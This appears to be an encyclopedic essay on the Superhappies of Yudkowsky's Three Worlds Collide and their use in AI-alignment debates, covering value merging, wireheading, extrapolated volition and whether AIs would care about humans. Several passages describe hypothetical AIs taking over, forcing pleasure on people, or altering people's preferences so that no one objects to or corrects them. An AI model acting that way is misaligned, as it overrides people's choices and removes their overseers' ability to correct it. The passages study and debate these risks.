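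A refusal still doesn't prove that an offer was unfair. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the slaveholders. Abolition would have been just as right if they had all refused the money, because the enslaved had far more at stake. The Lord Pilot has this history in mind when he calls for an invasion of the Babyeater worlds and quotes the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson. If the children's lives justify force, the adults' consent is not needed, and compensation makes the intervention gentler without turning it into a bargain. The same defense works for the treatment of humanity only if ordinary human suffering is also bad enough to override consent.

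The talks with Akon were flawed even by the Superhappies' standards. The Lady 3rd admits that she ought to hear the humans' proposal before giving hers, but goes ahead because they don't have one. She urges Akon to think quickly because Babyeater children are dying in the meantime, though her species thinks many times faster than his. The humans also withhold information, and in the Normal Ending they hide the suicides. A reader of the later rerun thought Akon should have warned her that many people would kill themselves. Without that warning, the Superhappies could not know how much harm their terms would do.

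### Merging values

Writers on LessWrong have since discussed a similar deal between machines. LessWrong's *Value handshakes* defines a values handshake as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences. The page quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another, from the Andromeda galaxy, wants thumbtacks. War would waste resources and might leave even the winner too weak to resist a third party. The two AIs could divide the universe, but the page lists advantages to merging their values instead. The merged AIs could put every resource to its best use without having to trade, and they would face any threat together.

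Another advantage of the Superhappies' proposal is that they start changing themselves before they change humanity, so humans do not have to rely on trust for that part of the deal. A strong party can break a promise once the weaker one cannot punish it, but it no longer has a motive to do so if it has changed what it wants.

The two AIs, however, merge to avoid a war that either might lose. They can also satisfy both sets of values by making some of each product. Human and Superhappy values are harder to combine. The Superhappies care about suffering wherever it occurs, so giving each species its own territory would not satisfy them. A person also cannot both keep the capacity for pain and lose it.

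A simple way to merge two utility functions is to multiply each by a weight, add them and choose the outcome with the highest total. With the invented numbers, the merged civilisation would force the change if human preferences had less than 20% of the weight, choose the Superhappies' offer between 20% and 25%, and choose the pain switch above 25%. It would never leave humans alone, because both species prefer the switch to that. The exact percentages depend on how each utility function is scaled. Agreeing to merge doesn't settle whether the result is fair, because that depends on the weights, and the Lady 3rd never says what hers are or how she chose them.

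Even fair weights might not stay fair. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies a machine that acts for two players with different beliefs and utility functions. If its policy cannot be improved for one player without making the other worse off, the machine gives more priority over time to the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If humans and Superhappies built a joint civilisation on these lines, the side that understood the world better would gradually get more of what it wanted. That side would probably be the Superhappies, because their science is more advanced.

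The Superhappies might lose that advantage if they kept meeting new species, since every merger would dilute their values further. Ten mergers on equal terms would leave their original values with less than 0.1% of the weight. Even if they kept 90% at each merger, they would have about 35% after ten. Their condition that total pleasure must not fall significantly would not fully protect them, since many insignificant losses can add up to a large one. But unlike the humans, the Superhappies could stop at any time by no longer offering to change themselves.

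## How the name is used in debates about AI and utopia

In February 2009, a reader of the True Ending asked why the Superhappies had taken on some of the Babyeaters' values even though talks between the two species had failed. Yudkowsky replied that they were being nice, which was "sort of the whole premise". He called them "as nice as an alien species can possibly get" while still being completely alien, with values that could never be reconciled with human ones. He said they were so nice that some of his readers agreed with their arguments, and he wondered "how that's going to turn out in real life".

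Yudkowsky didn't say what he expected to happen in real life. AI never worked in the story's world, so readers who see the Superhappies as a picture of AI are making that connection themselves. The two cases also differ in an important way, because Akon has to deal with minds that already exist, while the people who build an AI have some say in what it will want.

The name appears mainly in comments on LessWrong and rarely in books or papers. Several longer works discuss the same danger without using the name.

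### Pleasure by force

Some readers saw the Superhappies as a threat from the start. One thought they sounded like the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet. Another called them Lotuseaters, after the people in the *Odyssey* whose food makes sailors forget about going home. This reader found the Babyeaters much nicer, but acknowledged that this might only be because the Babyeaters lacked the power to impose their values on humans.

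In the usual AI version of this fear, programmers tell a machine to make people happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, calls such a machine the Maverick Nanny and doubts that the idea makes sense. He sees nothing insane in letting people choose the drip. But an AI would contradict itself if it forced the drip on screaming people while claiming they had asked for it. He questions whether anything so confused could count as intelligent.

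One reader answered him with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig, who had a computer work out the best diet for losing weight. The diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, which was correct for the problem as Dantzig had written it. His wife Anne could laugh at the recipe, but nobody will have that chance when machines act on their answers before anyone has read them.

Nobody gave the Superhappies an instruction that they could have misread. They also do things that an AI maximising human pleasure would not need to do. Such an AI might negotiate and make promises while people could still switch it off, but once it was safe from them it would have no reason to compensate them or learn to tell jokes. The Superhappies negotiate with a species they think they can overpower, and in the Normal Ending they begin to change themselves before they change anyone on Earth. They are also the honest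 side in the story, since the human ship gets away because they take Akon at his word, and the Lord Pilot later tells the president of Huygens that the crew arranged a plausible lie.

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, comes closer to the AI case. Its superintelligent AI, CelestAI, has instructions to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It uploads people into a virtual world where they live as ponies, and it creates friends to suit each of them. The novella is nominally horror, but one LessWrong writer thinks it mainly made readers want to enter its virtual world, much as some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted the Superhappies' deal.

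Iceman later withdrew the story as a forecast, arguing that language models work nothing like CelestAI and learn human values from text. That is reassuring only if the models come to share those values as well as know them. The Superhappies learn a great deal about human values within hours, but this affects how politely they deal with humans more than it affects what they aim to do.

### Kindness on the AI's own terms

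A LessWrong user posting as Clippy, an AI that cares only about paperclips, once accused humans of hypocrisy for wanting to live in a society that punishes people who refuse to cooperate, but not wanting to be punished themselves. Clippy asked how this differed from a Babyeater who supports the cull but, as a child, would like to be exempt. Another user replied that Clippy sounded like the Superhappies, who wouldn't punish anyone for failing to cooperate because they would change people's preferences until everyone liked cooperating best. Clippy denied the resemblance.

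In these debates, the name stands for a method that any sufficiently powerful agent could use, which is to change people who dislike their world instead of changing the world. An AI that judged its work by how satisfied people were might find this much easier, and it could do it without any ill will.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss the danger in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from how people treat nature. Even keen conservationists, who sincerely want to preserve nature, have other wishes that might lead them to get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, or find a way to numb animals while larvae eat them alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. The conservationist who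 would numb the animals is close to the Superhappies, since both would keep a species and take away its pain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also separate two things people might mean by an AI that cares a little. It could hold the full range of human values but give them little weight, in which case it would give people a good future in some corner of the universe once its other wants were satisfied. Or it could hold only some human values, and then no amount of spare resources would make it give people what they need. Their example is an AI that has every human value except the love of novelty and so repeats the same best day forever. They don't expect anyone to build exactly that, because engineers that skilled could probably avoid the mistake.

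The Superhappies are of the second kind when they arrive. Like humans, they value pleasure, truth and peace, but they place little value on individual choice. Their offer would bring them closer to humans on art and humour without making them care more about choice, which is what someone who objects to the offer most needs them to care about.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks Soares and Yudkowsky make useful kindness look rarer than it is. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he argued that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, enough to spend well over a millionth of their resources on it. AI systems might do the same, since developers train them to imitate people and to behave in ways people like. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Christiano also thought normal people would try something else if the weaker creatures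 hated their help. He conceded that some utilitarians might help humans in ways most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he regarded this as an unusual feature of utilitarians.

Soares doubted that human kindness is so respectful. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might want to teach humans something equally foreign to them. He also asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. By the end, he gave slightly more credence to the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive and warp them in a direction it preferred.

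The Superhappies do only moderately well by Christiano's standard. They adjust their terms and offer something in return, as a considerate helper might. But when the Babyeaters refuse, they use force, which makes them more like his utilitarians than his normal people. The story therefore gives no evidence about how often a kind AI would remake people, but it does show that an agent can be sincere, generous and well informed and still do so.

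An AI could care about suffering as much as the Superhappies do and be worse for humanity. In Edge's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes a highly superior AI that becomes an anti-natalist for purely ethical reasons. Anti-natalists think it is bad to come into existence, at least as a human. They generally don't want to kill anybody, but their position implies that humanity should stop having children and come to a peaceful end. Metzinger presents this scenario only as a conceivable outcome and a tool for thinking. The Superhappies, by contrast, want humans to go on existing and enjoy it.

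### Leaving people alone

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how agents with different values should treat each other. He thinks being nice includes giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. Liberal societies put this into practice with boundaries, such as property and control over one's own body. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips. A liberal may think this is a waste but will let them do it. Carlsmith calls the urge to interfere a meddling preference.

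Boundaries do not protect someone who tortures a child at home, and Carlsmith notices that Yudkowsky often uses examples like this when he wants people to favour intervention. The humans in *Three Worlds Collide* meet aliens who eat conscious children, rather than aliens who merely waste their planet on paperclips. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to extremely slow aliens who practise something like factory farming. In this scenario, Fridman is roughly in the Superhappies' position toward humanity, because he thinks much faster than his hosts, might be able to take over their world, and finds some of what they do unbearable. Carlsmith agrees that preventing such suffering can justify crossing a boundary, but he thinks Fridman should mostly leave the aliens alone if they are peaceful and only make paperclips.

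On this view, the Superhappies' demand to stop children's pain might count as protecting victims, but their demand to remove adults' embarrassment or heartbreak looks like meddling. The Lady 3rd could answer that her people feel the pain of others, so they don't regard anyone's suffering as private. Carlsmith admits that liberalism is not neutral and that people must draw on specifically human values to decide where the boundaries lie, so Akon can't expect the aliens to accept those boundaries. AI developers are better placed because they can try to build an AI that respects boundaries from the beginning.

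### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky had suggested another safeguard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), five years before he wrote the story. He warns that if programmers gave their own present values to an AI powerful enough to shape the future, they might end up like ancient Greeks imposing their morality on everyone who came later. He proposes that the AI should instead work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and act on the wishes that these wiser versions of people share.

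In his simplest example, a person wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. The person has decided on A, but their volition, in his sense, is for B. A helpful AI would hand over box B. Extrapolating a whole population's volition means doing this for much harder questions, including what people should value, and then checking where the answers agree.

The Superhappies do something similar when they tell Akon what human love of pleasure and truth implies. But they have their own preferences about the answer, and they seek a compromise between those and everyone else's. Yudkowsky's AI would have no such preferences. If people who knew everything the Superhappies know still wanted to be capable of heartbreak, the AI would let them keep that capacity.

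Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for this AI to stop people than to push them. It could warn them off a choice they would predictably regret, but it would need much stronger agreement among their wiser selves before taking a positive step that living people could not understand. The Superhappies' plan to abolish embarrassment within weeks, which frightens many people into suicide, would have to meet the higher standard.

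Nobody knows how to build such an AI. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that pointing an AI at human wishes indirectly is easier than listing every wish, and that humanity might one day manage it. They consider it unrealistic with current methods, which grow AIs that nobody understands. They think it matters much more that an AI let people correct it when they notice a mistake. The Superhappies' plan makes correction less and less likely, because it gradually changes the people who might object so that they no longer do.

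### If wiser people would accept

Extrapolated volition would not protect people from the Superhappies' offer if their wiser selves wanted to accept it. Many readers of the story were willing to accept after thinking about it for a few days. If human attachment to pain is partly status quo bias, better reasoning would weaken that attachment further.

Yudkowsky thinks a future would be worthless if people repeated one perfect experience forever or lived in machines that simulated a good life. Carlsmith replies that some of his own friends endorse futures like these. Perhaps they and Yudkowsky would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient assumption that nobody has properly defended.

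A supporter of the proposal can accept that if fully informed people would choose a life without pain, then refusing it was a mistake and the deaths at Huygens were for nothing. The Superhappies would still have acted badly, because they inferred the wishes of a whole species from a few conversations with one ship. If people's wiser selves disagreed, the AI would have no mandate to change everybody, but it could let individuals choose, except where those wiser selves agreed on a common rule, for example about children.

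Much then depends on how the AI makes people wiser before it consults them. In the discussion with Clippy, one user proposed counting a child's preference only if the child would keep it after becoming smarter and having time to reflect. The child must become smarter by some means other than growing up, because a grown Babyeater already knows it has escaped the cull. Another user asked why anyone should assume that, even then, a smarter Babyeater child would reject the cull.

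Similar choices could determine the answer for humans in advance. If the AI gave people untranslatable 2 and then asked whether they wanted to keep it, they would probably say yes. If it made them far more sympathetic, they might find the pain around them intolerable and want to abolish it, whatever else they lost. If it gave them only more facts and better reasoning, they might answer differently. Soares warns that people may also approve of every small change and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. That is a reason for the AI to extrapolate from people as they are before it alters anyone.

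### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky's proposal consults only humans, so aliens, animals and AIs matter only to the extent that humans, on reflection, would want them to. His reasons for consulting all of humanity and not just the programmers include fairness and doing what you would want others to do in your place. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons would apply to AIs with minds at least as capable as ours and very different values, if they already lived alongside people. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a version that includes sentient non-humans. One LessWrong commenter also thought that leaving them out was not quite just, but observed that few people would want their values to count no more than a mollusc's.

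In this respect, the Superhappies are more inclusive than Yudkowsky's AI. An AI that followed human volition might well rescue the Babyeater children, but it would give the Babyeaters' values no direct influence. The Superhappies build those values into the merged civilisation, which is why humans would have to eat infants. Giving every species a say would not necessarily protect humanity, either. If each mind had one vote, a species whose ships can double every thirty-five hours might soon outvote the others.
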